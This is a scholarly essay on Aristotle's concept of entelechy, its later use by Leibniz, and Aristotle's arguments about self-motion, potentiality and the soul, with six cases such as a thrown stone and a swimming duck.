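# Entelechy in Aristotle and Leibniz, and what makes a thing the source of its own actions

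## What can it mean to say that a thing is the source of what it does?

Aristotle coined the word "entelechy" in the fourth century BC for the condition of being complete or fully actual, as opposed to merely being able to be so. Two thousand years later, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz used it for simple substances that produce all their own changes. The two uses differ a good deal, but both philosophers were trying to work out when a change comes from the thing that changes and when the thing merely undergoes it. Philosophers of action, theoretical biologists and people who build formal models of agents still disagree about the answer.

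Ordinary speech distinguishes a duck that swims from a leaf that drifts, but the difference is hard to explain because "source" has several meanings. A thing can be the source of a change in one sense but not in the others.

### Six cases

- A stone flies across a field after someone throws it.
- A stone falls when someone pulls away the ledge under it.
- A clock ticks through the day after its owner winds it in the morning.
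- An acorn sprouts and grows into an oak.
- A duck swims upstream and makes headway against the current.
- A person raises an arm to vote.

Most people would say that the vote is something the person does and that the thrown stone does nothing. The cases in between are harder. Nobody pushes the falling stone. The clock runs for hours with nobody near it, while the oak needs sun and rain to grow, yet the oak seems to be more the source of its growth than the clock is of its ticking.

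### Energy, beginnings, control and ends

The source of a change can mean the place its energy comes from. By this measure the duck is the source of its swimming, since it burns its own reserves to beat the current. The clock also qualifies, because although its owner put the energy into the spring, by noon the spring is driving the wheels alone. The oak largely fails to qualify, because nearly all the energy it grows with comes from sunlight. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), a paper on what a system needs in order to count as an agent, raises a similar difficulty with a gliding bird. The wind carries the bird, which contributes only slight movements of its wings. It still seems right to say that the bird flies to its target, and the origin of the energy cannot explain why.

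"Source" can also mean the beginning of the causal chain. In *Physics*, Aristotle describes a man who moves his hand, which moves a stick, which moves a stone. He holds that the man moves the stone in a stricter sense than the stick does, because the man could move it without the stick, but the stick could not move it without the man. Likewise, when a ball rebounds from a wall, the real cause of its motion is the thrower. By this rule, the source of the thrown stone's flight is the thrower, and the source of the clock's ticking is whoever wound it.

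For living things, it is much less clear where to stop. The acorn came from another oak, and warmth and water set it growing. The duck may have smelled food upstream. Aristotle saw that when an animal seems to start walking from nothing, some part of its body is always in motion already. The surroundings may have caused that motion, which then stirs the animal's appetite or thought. We may therefore never find an absolute beginning inside the animal.

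On a more modest version, the source is simply the system whose changes regularly precede and predict changes in the other. Barandiaran and colleagues doubt that this is enough either. The statistical methods usually assume that the pattern of the data stays constant over time and that the interactions are roughly linear, which is often false. The methods also have trouble distinguishing an action from an accident, as when one person dives off a cliff into the sea and another falls. Gravity and air govern both descents in the same way except for a split second at the edge, so the statistics could distinguish them only with a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls.

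What separates the diver from the faller is control, and here Barandiaran and colleagues offer a definition. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of its environment, and Q all the conditions and constraints on how they interact. Let p be the part of those conditions that the agent can alter. Then, in slightly simplified notation:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during some interval of time T

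The equations for S and E have the same form. Each side changes depending on both, so the equations don't identify either side as the source. The asymmetry comes from p, because the agent's own state changes the terms of the interaction and the environment typically does nothing comparable. Before the jump, the diver's body interacts with solid ground. A few muscle movements then change p and put the diver in free fall. The same movements ten metres back from the edge would have produced a small hop, so control depends on circumstances. It also need not be continuous, since the diver needed it only at the jump.

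By this measure the duck controls its course, but the falling stone does not. Aristotle applied a similar test to the stone, arguing that a thing that can make itself walk can also make itself not walk, whereas heavy things cannot stop themselves from falling. The clock is a marginal case because its mechanism regulates how fast the spring unwinds but cannot detect that the clock is running slow and correct it.

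An account based on control is still incomplete. In Parkinson's disease a person's limbs shake, and the movement comes from that person's own body, but nobody counts the tremor as something the person does. Barandiaran and colleagues explain that this is because the shaking isn't governed by any norm or goal of the person's own. So "source" can also mean the thing whose ends the change serves. Like the other meanings, this one is not enough by itself. When a cat warms her kitten, the warming meets the kitten's own need, but the cat does the warming.

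A clock has no standard of its own for working well or badly. The French philosopher René Descartes observed in 1641 that a badly made clock follows the laws of its nature just as closely as a good one. It tells the wrong time only by the clockmaker's standard. An oak dying of drought seems different, since things are going badly for the oak whether or not anybody wanted a tree there. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that living things have standards of their own because they must keep rebuilding themselves to exist and can fail at it, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow its orbit.

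With modern physics and biology filling in the details, the six cases come out as follows.

| Case | Energy | Beginning of the chain | Control | Ends served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrown stone | The thrower | The thrower | The thrower, until release | The thrower's |
| Falling stone | Whatever once raised it | Whoever removed the ledge | Nothing | None |
| Wound-up clock | Its own spring, which the owner wound | The owner | Its mechanism, to the maker's design | The owner's |
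| Growing oak | Sunlight | The acorn, or the parent tree | The oak | The oak's |
| Duck swimming upstream | The duck's reserves | Open to dispute | The duck | The duck's |
| Person raising an arm | The person's body | Open to dispute | The person | The person's |

The clock and the oak are nearly opposites, since the clock has its energy inside and its ends outside, while the oak has its energy outside and its ends inside. The column for beginnings is the only one with no firm answer for the duck or the arm, the two cases most people would pick as the clearest examples of doing something.

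In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, his main work on how to live, Aristotle calls an action forced when its starting-point lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when the wind carries someone off. An action is voluntary when the person knows the circumstances and the starting-point for moving the limbs is in that person, who then has the power to act or not. This distinction is enough for assigning praise and blame, but it does not settle whether the person is really the cause or only the place where the causes meet. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, describe the modern worry that some nerve activity or chemical pathway within the organism may cause the movement, and that calling the organism the cause is just a convenience.

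### The concepts behind the debate

Aristotle and Leibniz both discuss these matters in a vocabulary that takes some explaining.

A substance is a basic individual thing that has properties and persists while they change. The duck is a substance, and its weight and its position in the stream are properties of it. Substance matters here because a change can come from a thing only if there is a single thing for it to come from. Barandiaran and colleagues make the related demand that an agent distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer's help. A desk, a lamp and a pen, by contrast, form a "workplace" because somebody finds it useful to group them.

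Matter is what a thing consists of, and form is what makes it the kind of thing it is. The same bricks and beams can be a heap or a house, depending on their form. But not all matter can take every form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Natural Philosophy* points out that nobody can build a house from liquid water.

Potentiality is a thing's ability to become, do or undergo something, and actuality is its really being or doing it. An acorn, unlike a pebble, is potentially an oak. Aristotle thinks many potentialities come in matched pairs, such as fire's power to heat and water's power to be heated. When the two meet and nothing interferes, the water warms up.

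That pairing underlies the contrast between acting and undergoing. Aristotle holds that when one person teaches another, the teaching and the learning are a single process, which takes place in the learner. Descartes starts from a similar thought in *The Passions of the Soul*, that whatever is a passion (an undergoing) with regard to one subject is an action with regard to something else. When someone throws a stone, the throw and the stone's flight are the same event under two descriptions. This makes self-motion puzzling, since a thing that moves itself would have to both act and undergo that action at once.

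Aristotle recognises four kinds of cause, or four ways of answering the question "why?". Two are matter and form. The third, the efficient cause, is the primary source of a change, as a father is of a child, or an adviser of what someone does on that advice. The fourth, the final cause, is what the change is for. In Aristotle's example, a man walks for the sake of his health. A final cause need not be a conscious purpose, since Aristotle counts results of nature, as well as those of thought, as happening for the sake of something. The growth of an oak therefore has a final cause even though the oak plans nothing.

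Two of the four senses of "source" fit this scheme well. The beginning of the chain is an efficient cause, and the ends served are final causes. Control has no exact counterpart, though form probably comes nearest. Energy has none, although the English word descends from Aristotle's *energeia*, meaning activity or being at work.

### What Aristotle and Leibniz were answering

Aristotle (384–322 BC) spent about twenty years in the Athenian school of Plato (about 429–347 BC), whose answer to the question was that soul is the source of motion. In the *Laws*, Plato argues that when one thing moves another, which in turn moves a third, the first mover in the chain cannot get its motion from something else. He adds that if everything in the world came to a standstill, motion could begin again only in something able to move itself, because nothing else would be moving to set it off. He takes self-motion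 to be the mark of being alive, and he defines soul as the motion that can move itself. In the *Phaedrus*, he uses the same idea to distinguish bodies that have a soul, whose motion comes from within, from those that get their motion from outside and have no soul.

Plato's soul also thinks. The motions by which it moves bodies include wish, forethought and opinion, and *Self-Motion and Cognition* (Campbell 2021) argues that for Plato the soul moves things specifically by means of its thoughts. This account fits the raised arm better than the oak, but Campbell accepts the consequence that on Plato's view even the souls of plants have some form of cognition.

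Aristotle kept the premise that a chain of movers must stop somewhere, but he doubted that anything could, as a whole, both cause and undergo the same motion. He also drew the main boundary differently, between things that have a nature and things that don't. In the *Physics* (mid-fourth century BC), a thing has a nature if it has within itself a principle of motion and rest. Animals and plants have such a principle, and so do earth, air, fire and water, which are not alive. Beds and coats have one only through the materials they are made of. Borrowing an example from the sophist Antiphon, Aristotle remarks that if someone planted a wooden bed and it sprouted, it would produce wood, not a bed.

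The principle also has to belong to the thing because of what it is. A doctor who cures himself has the source of the cure within him, but only because he happens to be both doctor and patient. By this standard, the falling stone is much more the source of its own motion than the clock is, because it has a natural tendency to move downward, although Aristotle adds that this is a source of undergoing motion and not of causing it.

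Leibniz (1646–1716) faced an account of nature that had dropped inner principles of this sort. Descartes, in *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), held that the nature of body consists only in extension, that is, in taking up space in length, breadth and depth. Weight, hardness and colour are not part of it. A stone therefore has no tendency of its own to fall. Descartes explained its weight by tiny globules that move around the earth and drive earthy particles towards the centre, so a falling stone is pushed just as a thrown one is. He described the human body as a kind of machine that would make many of its movements even without a mind, and he called it an error to believe that the soul gives the body its movement and heat.

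Physicists abandoned final causes along with the inner principles. McLaughlin's *Final Causes and the Clockwork Universe* traces this to the image of the world as a clock. Clockwork only passes motion from wheel to wheel, unlike a mill, which grinds flour, or a loom, which makes cloth. A physicist who models the world on a clock therefore has no reason to ask what its motion is for.

Leibniz never wrote one standard statement of his philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* explains that readers have to piece it together from essays, letters and unpublished drafts that span more than thirty years. Leibniz admired the new mechanics and contributed to it. But a body that is only extension can only be pushed, divided and rearranged, and Leibniz could find nothing in it that would make it act. He returned to Aristotle's term "entelechy" for the source of action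 he thought was missing.

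## What did Aristotle mean by entelechy?

Nobody has found *entelecheia*, the word Leibniz revived, in a text older than Aristotle. Aristotle usually gave technical meanings to common words, such as those for form and power, but this word was new. He used it more than a hundred times without ever properly defining it, so readers have to work out its meaning from its parts and from the arguments in which he used it.

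### Completeness and work

*Enteles* was an ordinary adjective meaning complete or full-grown, from *telos*, an end or completion. *Echein* means to have or to hold, and Greeks also used it to describe something's condition, as in *kalōs echei*, "things are going well". The compound *entelecheia* therefore means something like holding in a complete condition. The translator Joe Sachs, in his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on motion in Aristotle, adds that a Greek listener would probably have heard a pun on *endelecheia*, a familiar word for persistence spelled with a d in place of the t. Sachs thinks Aristotle wanted both ideas, completeness and the continuing effort of staying complete, and he translates the word as "being-at-work-staying-itself". Aristotle never explains the pun, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one.

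De Ribera-Martin notes in *New Light on the Notion of entelecheia* that scholars agree on the parts of the word but not on how they fit together. The standard Greek dictionary derives it from a phrase for being at an end. Blair, in *The Meaning of "Energeia" and "Entelecheia" in Aristotle*, prefers the slightly different "having an end within". A runner who has crossed the line is at an end, whereas a healthy animal has its end within it and carries on living. Sentesy (2020) supports Blair's reading in *Aristotle's Ontology of Change*, arguing that for Aristotle *telos* primarily means wholeness, and only derivatively the last item in a sequence.

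The companion word *energeia*, being at work, comes from *ergon*, a work or deed. At *Metaphysics* 1050a21–23, Aristotle argues that a thing's work is its end and its *energeia* is its work, which is why the name *energeia* extends to *entelecheia*. A few lines earlier, he compares nature with a teacher, who has succeeded once the pupil is visibly at work.

Sachs illustrates the connection with a fish that looks like a rock and lies still on the seabed. It seems to be doing nothing, but it stays a fish only by constantly taking in material and turning it into parts of itself.

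### One idea or two?

Aristotle often uses *energeia* and *entelecheia* as if they were interchangeable. Blair counted 537 occurrences of *energeia* and 116 of *entelecheia*, and for every use of *entelecheia* he found a use of *energeia* in exactly the same sense. He still thinks the words differ in meaning. He takes *energeia* to mean "activity" and *entelecheia* to mean "having one's end within", and he thinks the usual translation, "actuality", is wrong for both.

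Blair explains the overlap by how Aristotle's thinking developed. As a young man in Plato's school, Aristotle coined *energeia* for what a living thing does when it uses a power, as an animal with sight does when it looks. Later he rejected Plato's theory that forms exist apart from things, and he needed a word for the form inside a thing. What makes a stone a stone does not look like an activity, so he coined a more static word, *entelecheia*. Eventually he decided that having one's end within is always an activity of some kind, and he stopped using the second word. This would explain why Aristotle opens *Metaphysics* IX by promising to discuss potentiality and *entelecheia*, but then uses *energeia* sixty times and *entelecheia* only six. But Blair's account also depends on an earlier version of that book, now lost, and scholars still disagree about the order in which Aristotle wrote his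 treatises.

Sachs thinks that *energeia* and *entelecheia* have very different meanings but work as synonyms, because in Aristotle's world whatever is complete has to keep working to stay complete. Sentesy replies that if the words were interchangeable, Aristotle would not have coined both or argued that their meanings converge. He reads the *Physics* as assigning *energeia* to each party in a change, such as the builder or the bricks, and *entelecheia* to the whole event they take part in. Kosman (1969), in *Aristotle's Definition of Motion*, takes *entelecheia* to mean the state of having reached completeness.

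These positions are closer than they look, because all four scholars distinguish the senses of the words. They disagree mainly over whether being complete always consists in doing something. It plausibly does for a fish, but to extend the claim to a stone, Sachs has to rely on Aristotle's physics, in which a stone at rest is straining to keep its place at the centre of the universe. Without that physics, equating completeness with work is much more convincing for organisms than for stones.

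### Bricks on the way to being a house

In *Physics* III.1 (201a10–11), Aristotle defines change as the entelechy of what is potentially something, insofar as it is potentially that. He means change of every kind, including growing, warming up, coming into existence and moving from place to place. The definition seems odd because an entelechy involves being complete, and a half-built house is not complete.

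A pile of bricks is actually bricks and potentially a house. Being bricks is an actuality but not a change, because the bricks are just as much bricks when nobody touches them. The clause "insofar as it is potentially that" excludes this case. Aristotle makes the same point about bronze. Being bronze is different from being able to become something else, even though both are true of the same lump of metal. If they were the same by definition, being bronze would be a change. He adds that a single body is capable of both health and illness, but that these must be two capabilities, or being well and being ill would be the same.

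That leaves two candidates for the entelechy of the bricks as buildable: the house and the process of building it. Aristotle rules out the house because "when there is a house, the buildable no longer exists" (translated by Cohen, 2008, in *Aristotle's Definition of Kinêsis*). The bricks are most fully buildable while the builder is laying them. So their entelechy as buildable is the process of building, which is a change. The same account covers learning, healing, ripening and ageing.

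W. D. Ross, who supervised the Oxford translation of Aristotle's works, concluded that *entelecheia* in this definition must mean "actualization", the passage from potentiality to actuality. He thought the word could not have its usual meaning of "actuality", because the actuality of a potential house ought to be a house, and a house is not a change.

Kosman objects that Ross's definition is circular, because a passage is itself a kind of change. Thomas Aquinas had made the same objection in the thirteenth century. Ross's reading also makes the clause "insofar as it is potentially that" redundant. If we do give the clause a role, the definition picks out the wrong process. Actualizing bricks as a potential house would be whatever process first makes them a potential house, which is brickmaking.

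Ross also suggested that the potentiality in question is the bricks' potentiality for being made into a house. Kosman replies that change would then be the actuality of a potentiality for undergoing change, which is about as informative as defining white as the actuality of what is potentially white. Kosman finds much the same suggestion in Aquinas, who therefore only partly supports him against Ross.

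Aquinas's account is that change is actuality and potentiality present together. Water on a fire is already somewhat warm and can still become hotter, and its heating consists in its being both. Sachs admires this account but thinks it fails. Lukewarm water taken off the fire is also somewhat warm and able to become hotter, but it isn't heating up. We could add that the fire is acting on the water only in the first case, but then we would be relying on the idea of change again.

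Kosman's solution starts from an ambiguity in ordinary speech. A man who spends the summer improving his stutter probably stutters less by the end of it, but an actor preparing for a part may stutter more, and more convincingly. To perfect something incomplete can mean replacing it with something better or bringing it out fully as the thing it is. The finished house replaces the bricks' potentiality, as fluent speech replaces a stutter. Building brings that potentiality out fully *as* a potentiality, which is what the puzzling clause in the definition means. Kosman also gives the example of a journey from Philadelphia to Berkeley. His potentiality for being in Berkeley is dormant while he sits in Philadelphia, fully active while he drives through Council Bluffs, and over when he arrives.

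Sentesy disagrees with Kosman about what the materials are potentially. A plank could end up in a wall, a door or a floor, so nothing in it points to a house. The activity of building completes it as building material, and that activity ends because the builders stop, not because a potentiality has been used up. The stones of a temple can later go into a church. Kosman can reply that Aristotle describes bronze as potentially a statue, never as potentially undergoing sculpture. Sentesy's version is also open to the complaint about defining white. He concedes part of it in *The Hermeneutic Problem of Potency and Activity in Aristotle*, noting that *Metaphysics* IX defines a power as a source of change, so that Aristotle explains change and power partly by each other. He denies that the circle is vicious, since we have experience of change to start from.

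Kosman's reading has the best support because it keeps the usual meaning of *entelecheia* and leaves no part of the definition redundant. But it does not make clear what it means for a potentiality to be "fully at work", unless that is just another name for change. Aristotle's best examples of the idea come from his work on the soul.

### Having grammar and using it

In *De Anima* (*On the Soul*) II.5, Aristotle distinguishes three ways of being a knower. A child who has never studied grammar is potentially a knower because human beings can learn it. An adult who has studied grammar but is thinking about dinner is also potentially a knower, but in a different way, because they can use the knowledge at will if nothing outside interferes. A person who is now using grammar to read a word is a knower in the fullest sense.

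Later readers sorted these into levels. The condition in the middle row of the table has two names because it is an achievement compared with ignorance but only a capacity compared with using knowledge.

| Person | Relation to grammar | Level | Animal counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child who has not studied it | Able to learn it | First potentiality | Seed before fertilisation |
| Adult thinking about dinner | Has it, isn't using it | Second potentiality, or first actuality | Sleeping animal |
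| Adult reading a word | Using it | Second actuality | Waking animal |

Learning takes a person from the top row to the middle one, and it is an ordinary change in which knowledge replaces ignorance. Using that knowledge takes the person from the middle row to the bottom one. The knowledge remains while the person uses it, and Kosman remarks that use often enriches it. Aristotle hesitates to call this second step a change at all.

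The scale also clarifies the definition of change. For Kosman, the bricks in their heap correspond to the adult who has grammar and isn't using it, and building corresponds to the reading. No extra process is needed to bring the bricks' potentiality into play, only a builder who exercises the skill of building, just as a literate adult needs no further learning before reading. A house under construction lies between a heap of bricks and a finished house, which may suggest putting building in the middle row, as Cohen's classroom summary of Kosman does. Kosman considers that comparison and rejects it.

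### The soul as a first entelechy

Aristotle derives his definition of the soul from the same scale. A living body is a natural body that has life. The body is what has the life, so it plays the part of matter, and the soul must instead be the form of a natural body that potentially has life. Form is actuality, so the soul is an actuality of such a body. A duck has a soul even when it is asleep, and sleep is like knowledge that is not being used. In the translation at Classics in the History of Psychology, Aristotle therefore concludes that the soul is actuality in the sense of "knowledge as possessed". It is the first entelechy of a natural body that potentially has life. He calls it "first" because each individual possesses knowledge before using it.

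Aristotle uses "potentially has life" to describe a body that already has a soul, not a lifeless body waiting for one. He says that a seed is only potentially a body of that sort. A living body has life "potentially" in the sense that it can exercise its powers, such as seeing or walking, even when it is not exercising them.

A body needs suitable parts for such activities, so Aristotle also describes it as "organized". He thinks even plants are organized, since their leaves shelter the fruit and their roots take in food as a mouth does.

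In *De Anima* II.1, Aristotle tests his definition of the soul on an axe. If an axe were a natural body, its soul would be what it is to be an axe, and without this it would be an axe in name only. But an axe has no soul, because a soul belongs only to a natural body with a source of motion and rest in itself. The eye is a closer comparison. If an eye were an animal, its soul would be sight. Sight here is the capacity to see, not the act of seeing or an extra part inside the eye. A working eye keeps this capacity even when its lids are closed, while a blind eye lacks it.

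Aristotle therefore thinks it as pointless to ask whether soul and body are one as to ask whether wax and its shape are. Menn, in *Aristotle's Definition of Soul and the Programme of the De Anima*, connects the popularity of the *De Anima* with this view of soul and body. Aristotle seems to offer a middle way between materialism and dualism, because he holds that the soul is a different type of thing from the body but does not exist independently of it.

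Some scholars go further and call the soul a capacity. *Body and Soul in Aristotle* supports this by pointing out that a first actuality is also a second potentiality. Julian (2015), in *The Source of Life*, argues that Aristotle's definitions make the soul the capacity for the activity of life. This fits both the sleeping duck and the eye if "capacity" means a developed ability, like the literate adult's. The child's ability to learn is also a capacity, but a soul could not be a capacity of that kind.

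### Processes and activities

Building a house and looking at one are both ways of being at work, but they are related to their ends differently. In *Metaphysics* IX.6, Aristotle uses the example of slimming. People who are slimming are not yet slim, and when they become slim the slimming is over. Similarly, nobody has learned a thing while still learning it. But a person who is seeing something has already seen it. The passage is controversial, and Kosman argues that it is about ends, though readers often take it as a remark about tenses. A process such as building aims at a result, the house, that will put a stop to it. Seeing aims at nothing beyond seeing, so it is complete at every moment it lasts. Walking can be of either kind, since a walk to a particular place is a process, while a stroll is its own end.

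The *Nicomachean Ethics* makes a related point about building a temple, in a passage that Sentesy analyses. Fitting the stones together is different from fluting a column, and neither is the making of the temple. The making is complete only over the whole time it takes, or at the final moment. Seeing is not divided into different parts in this way.

Aristotle can therefore call change an entelechy and also call it incomplete. Change is incomplete, he says, because the thing at work in it is itself incomplete. Kosman takes this to mean that bricks, considered as a potential house, are by definition on the way to something else, however fully they are at work. Sentesy takes it to mean that bricks can do nothing without a builder. Both explanations fit bricks, but only Kosman's also fits a growing oak. The oak needs no outside builder, but its growth is still directed at something beyond growing,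 the mature tree.

### Why a new word?

Greek already had a noun for having, *hexis*, which Aristotle used for settled states such as skills and habits. De Ribera-Martin argues that embryos show why calling the soul a *hexis* of the body would not have been enough.

In *Generation of Animals*, Aristotle asks whether an embryo has a soul. It must have one in some way, because it is already forming its own organs from a principle inside it. But it can't see before it has eyes or walk before it has legs. Because it has the principle but cannot yet exercise most of its powers, the embryo is unlike both the child who has not studied grammar, who lacks the knowledge altogether, and the adult who has studied it, who can use it at will. Aristotle answers that embryos have soul potentially and finished animals have it actually.

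There are two ways of having a soul, one incomplete and one complete, and *hexis* does not distinguish them. De Ribera-Martin proposes that Aristotle coined *entelecheia*, built from "complete" and "have", for the complete way. He finds a parallel in Aristotle's account of change, where an activity is incomplete because the thing engaged in it is incomplete. An embryo would likewise have its soul incompletely because its body is unfinished.

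The argument explains the form of the word well, but is weaker as an account of how Aristotle came to invent it. In the passages about embryos, Aristotle writes of having soul "in *energeia*", and the link to *entelecheia* is De Ribera-Martin's own. Blair also counts only two uses of *entelecheia* in the biological works, compared with forty-four of *energeia*, which is evidence against a biological origin.

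On any of these readings, an entelechy in Aristotle is a condition of a thing, not an extra thing inside it. Building is an entelechy of bricks, but the builder starts it. Aristotle uses other words for what starts a change. One is "nature", the inner principle that an oak has and a bed lacks. Another is "power", which, in the sense that concerns change, means a source of change in something else, or in the thing itself considered as something else, as when a doctor cures himself. In living things the source is the soul. The soul is also an entelechy, because it is the condition of a body that is complete enough to live, but calling it one doesn't explain how it makes the duck's feet paddle.

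## Can anything move itself, on Aristotle's account?

We need to know whether a duck moves itself before we ask how its soul could make it swim, and Aristotle's physics seems to give conflicting answers. In *Physics* II.1, he holds that natural things have an inner principle of motion, so the swimming should come from the duck. In *Physics* VIII, he argues that everything in motion has a mover and that nothing can move itself as a whole, yet he still calls animals self-movers.

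Aristotle thinks there has always been motion and always will be, and in *Physics* VIII.2 he considers an objection from animals. An animal lies still and then gets up, although nothing has pushed it. If motion can begin from nothing in an animal, which is a small world, perhaps it once began from nothing in the universe as a whole. Coren (2019) notes in *Aristotle on Animal Self-Motion* that Aristotle considers this the greatest difficulty for his view that motion is eternal. So he has to explain how an animal differs from something that is only pushed along, such as driftwood, without letting the animal create motion from nothing.

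### A mover, but not always an outside one

The two books of the *Physics* conflict less than they seem to, because a thing's mover need not be something else. The Greek text at the Logic Museum is clearer on this than most translations. Aristotle's summary at 255b31–256a3 uses *hypo tinos*, "by something", for every kind of motion, and adds *hyp' allou*, "by something else", only for forced motion. An animal therefore counts as moved by something if something in it moves the rest. Aristotle says that nobody doubts that an animal in motion has a mover, but that it is unclear how to tell the mover from what it moves. He suspects that the two are distinct in an animal, much as they are in a ship.

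*Physics* VII.1 is harder to reconcile with self-motion, because Aristotle seems to argue there that everything in motion has a mover other than itself, which would rule self-motion out. Coren thinks even this argument allows a qualified kind of self-motion, in which the whole duck moves itself, but only because of its parts, including its soul.

Aristotle also distinguishes natural motion from forced motion, and a single event can be both. When a duck takes off, the duck as a whole moves naturally, since the source of the flight is in it. But its body consists largely of earthy material, which naturally goes down, so the ascent is unnatural for that material.

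### Why a falling stone is not a self-mover

The hardest case for Aristotle is the falling stone, or the flame that rises. The motion is natural and nothing seems to be causing it. His best-known reason for denying that the stone moves itself is that it cannot stop. In VIII.4, he gives three more:

- Self-motion is peculiar to living things.
- A thing that moved itself would not be limited to one kind of motion, yet fire only ever goes up.
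- A stone is the same stuff all the way through, so no part of it is suited to act while another part is suited to undergo the action.

The appeal to living things nearly assumes the conclusion. The point about uniform stuff matters most for what follows, because Aristotle will argue that every self-mover must have this sort of internal division.

Aristotle still has to explain what moves the stone, and he does so with the two levels of potentiality that he illustrates elsewhere with grammar. Water is potentially light because it can turn into air, just as a child who has not learned to read is potentially literate. Air trapped under water is potentially light as a literate adult who is not reading is potentially a reader. It already has what it needs to rise, and will do so at once unless something prevents it. Its mover is therefore whatever made it light or whatever removes the obstacle.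 Someone who removes an obstacle causes the motion only incidentally, as when they pull a pillar from under a roof or take a stone off a wineskin that it was holding under water.

This is how Aristotle reconciles the two books. The stone does have an inner principle of motion, as *Physics* II.1 requires, but it is a principle of undergoing motion. Coren applies the same reasoning to a rag, the water and a duck in a creek. The water carries the rag and seems to flow by itself, but only the duck can move itself.

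But by Aristotle's own rule in *Physics* II.3, this explanation leaves nothing at work moving the stone while it falls. The rule is that a particular cause actually at work exists for just as long as its effect, as a healer does with the person being healed. Whatever produced the stone may have been gone long before the ledge gave way, and whoever removed the ledge is only an incidental cause. Aristotle can say that something made the stone heavy, but then the stone has a mover only in a looser sense than a cart pulled by a horse does.

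### Where the oak stands

Aristotle's remarks support different answers to whether plants move themselves. In *Physics* II.1 he counts growth among the changes that have an inner principle, and in VIII.6 he gives the whole class of living things as an example of self-movers. But in VIII.2 he says that an animal originates only its movement from place to place. Growing, shrinking and breathing go on while the animal is at rest, and in VIII.6 he attributes them to the surrounding air and the many things that enter the body. If an animal's growth comes from outside, a plant's presumably does too.

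In *Physics* VIII.7, Aristotle says that plants stay where they are because they lack the necessary organs. Movement from place to place is the last kind of change a developing creature acquires, and it is what a self-mover produces in the strictest sense. Coren concludes that a duck's swimming is more self-directed than a tree's growth and metabolism.

It seems best to treat this as a difference of degree. Unlike the stone, the oak has a soul, whose powers include nourishing and maintaining the body. But it has no perception or desire that could make it start or stop growing. If self-motion requires being able to stop, the oak is hardly more of a self-mover than the stone.

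### Why nothing can move itself as a whole

In *Physics* VIII.5, Aristotle argues that a chain of movers has to end, either in something that moves itself or in something that does not move at all. He agrees with Plato that a self-mover is more truly a cause than something that only passes motion on. He then asks how a self-mover could work. The central argument, at 257a33–b27, has six steps:

1. Anything that moves in its own right is divisible, so we can ask whether all of it or only part of it does the moving.
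2. Suppose that all of it moves all of it. Then it causes and undergoes one and the same change, like a teacher who is learning the very lesson she is teaching.
3. A thing that is changing is only potentially what it is changing into. Water that is heating up is not yet hot. This follows from the definition of change as an incomplete entelechy.
4. A thing that causes a change is already actual in the relevant way. It takes something hot to heat the water. In the translation at Lit2Go, "that which produces the form is always something that possesses it".
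5. A thing that heated itself as a whole would therefore be hot and not hot at the same time and in the same respect.
6. That is impossible, so in any self-mover one part causes the motion and another part undergoes it.

Let F be the condition that a change leads to, such as being hot or knowing geometry. If x is making itself F, then x is already F (by step 4) and not yet F (by step 3), which is a contradiction.

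Aristotle next rules out two ways of avoiding an unmoved part. First, the two parts cannot move each other, because then neither would come first, and each would undergo the same change it was causing. The part that causes the motion also doesn't need anything to move it in return, so we can suppose that nothing does, which makes it an unmoved mover. Second, it doesn't help to say that the whole moves itself because some part of it moves itself. That part would then be the real self-mover, since it could go on moving itself without the rest, and the same argument would apply to it.

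A self-mover therefore consists of A, which causes motion without being in motion, and B, which A moves. There may also be a C that B drags along, such as a strand of weed caught on the duck's foot. We can say that ABC as a whole moves itself, but if the weed comes off, AB still moves itself, whereas B and C would not move without A.

Aristotle also asks whether the remainder could still move itself if someone cut a piece off A or B. If it could, AB was never the basic self-mover. He answers that a self-mover may be divisible in principle and yet lose its power to move itself once someone actually divides it. This is plausible for animals. A duck, for example, can't swim after being cut in half.

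### Must a cause already have what it gives?

The argument depends heavily on step 4. *The Relationship of the Unmoved Mover and the Self-Mover*, a study of how later Platonists combined Plato with Aristotle, discusses a principle of this kind under the name "transmission theory of causation". On this theory, a thing can make something else F only if it is F itself, as when fire heats a pot because the fire is hot. But other examples count against the theory, such as death, since the cause of a death does not have to be dead. A weaker version requires only that the cause not have the opposite property, so that nothing cold could heat the pot. Even this looks doubtful, because striking cold flint against cold steel makes a hot spark.

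The same study suggests that Plato relied on the principle when he made the soul a self-mover. If only what is F can make something F, then only something in motion can set a body in motion. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato also argues that the soul is immortal. A thing moved by something else can stop moving, and then it stops living, but a thing that moves itself never stops, because it would have to abandon itself to do so. He adds that the soul cannot have come from anything earlier, or it would not be a true beginning, and that if souls could perish, the heavens would collapse and nothing could start them again. In the *Laws*, he ranks the motions of soul above those of bodies, calling the first "primary-work" and the second "secondary-work", adjectives he seems to have coined.

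Aristotle cannot accept the principle in Plato's form, since it would make an unmoved mover impossible. He points out that a teacher is not being taught the lesson and that a thrower is not being thrown. The cause must already have the condition that the change leads to, but it need not be undergoing the change. This answers Plato and works well for heat and knowledge. It is much less clear for movement from place to place, because a duck's soul is not already upstream when it moves the duck there.

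The natural reply is that the duck has its destination in view. Similarly, a builder has the form of a house in mind before the house exists, and Aristotle says in *Physics* II.3 that a builder builds by virtue of the art of building. But if having something in mind counts as having it, step 5 no longer produces a contradiction. A sick doctor has health in the sense that he knows what it is, though his body lacks it. He can therefore cure himself without contradiction, even though the whole man is treating the whole man.

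Aristotle would say that the doctor acts as a doctor and undergoes the treatment as a patient. That is true, and it protects the claim that nothing acts on itself in the same respect. But two respects do not have to be two separate parts. The argument therefore shows only that every self-mover must have some difference between what acts and what is acted on, which is a narrower conclusion than step 6. This may be enough for Aristotle, because he doesn't think of soul and body as two pieces of matter.

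A duck is a self-mover only in a derivative sense. Its soul moves its body, but the soul itself cannot be in motion except incidentally, as when the duck carries it upstream. Aristotle thinks even this incidental motion disqualifies animal souls from keeping the heavens turning forever, which he thinks requires a mover that does not move in any way.

### How the duck gets going

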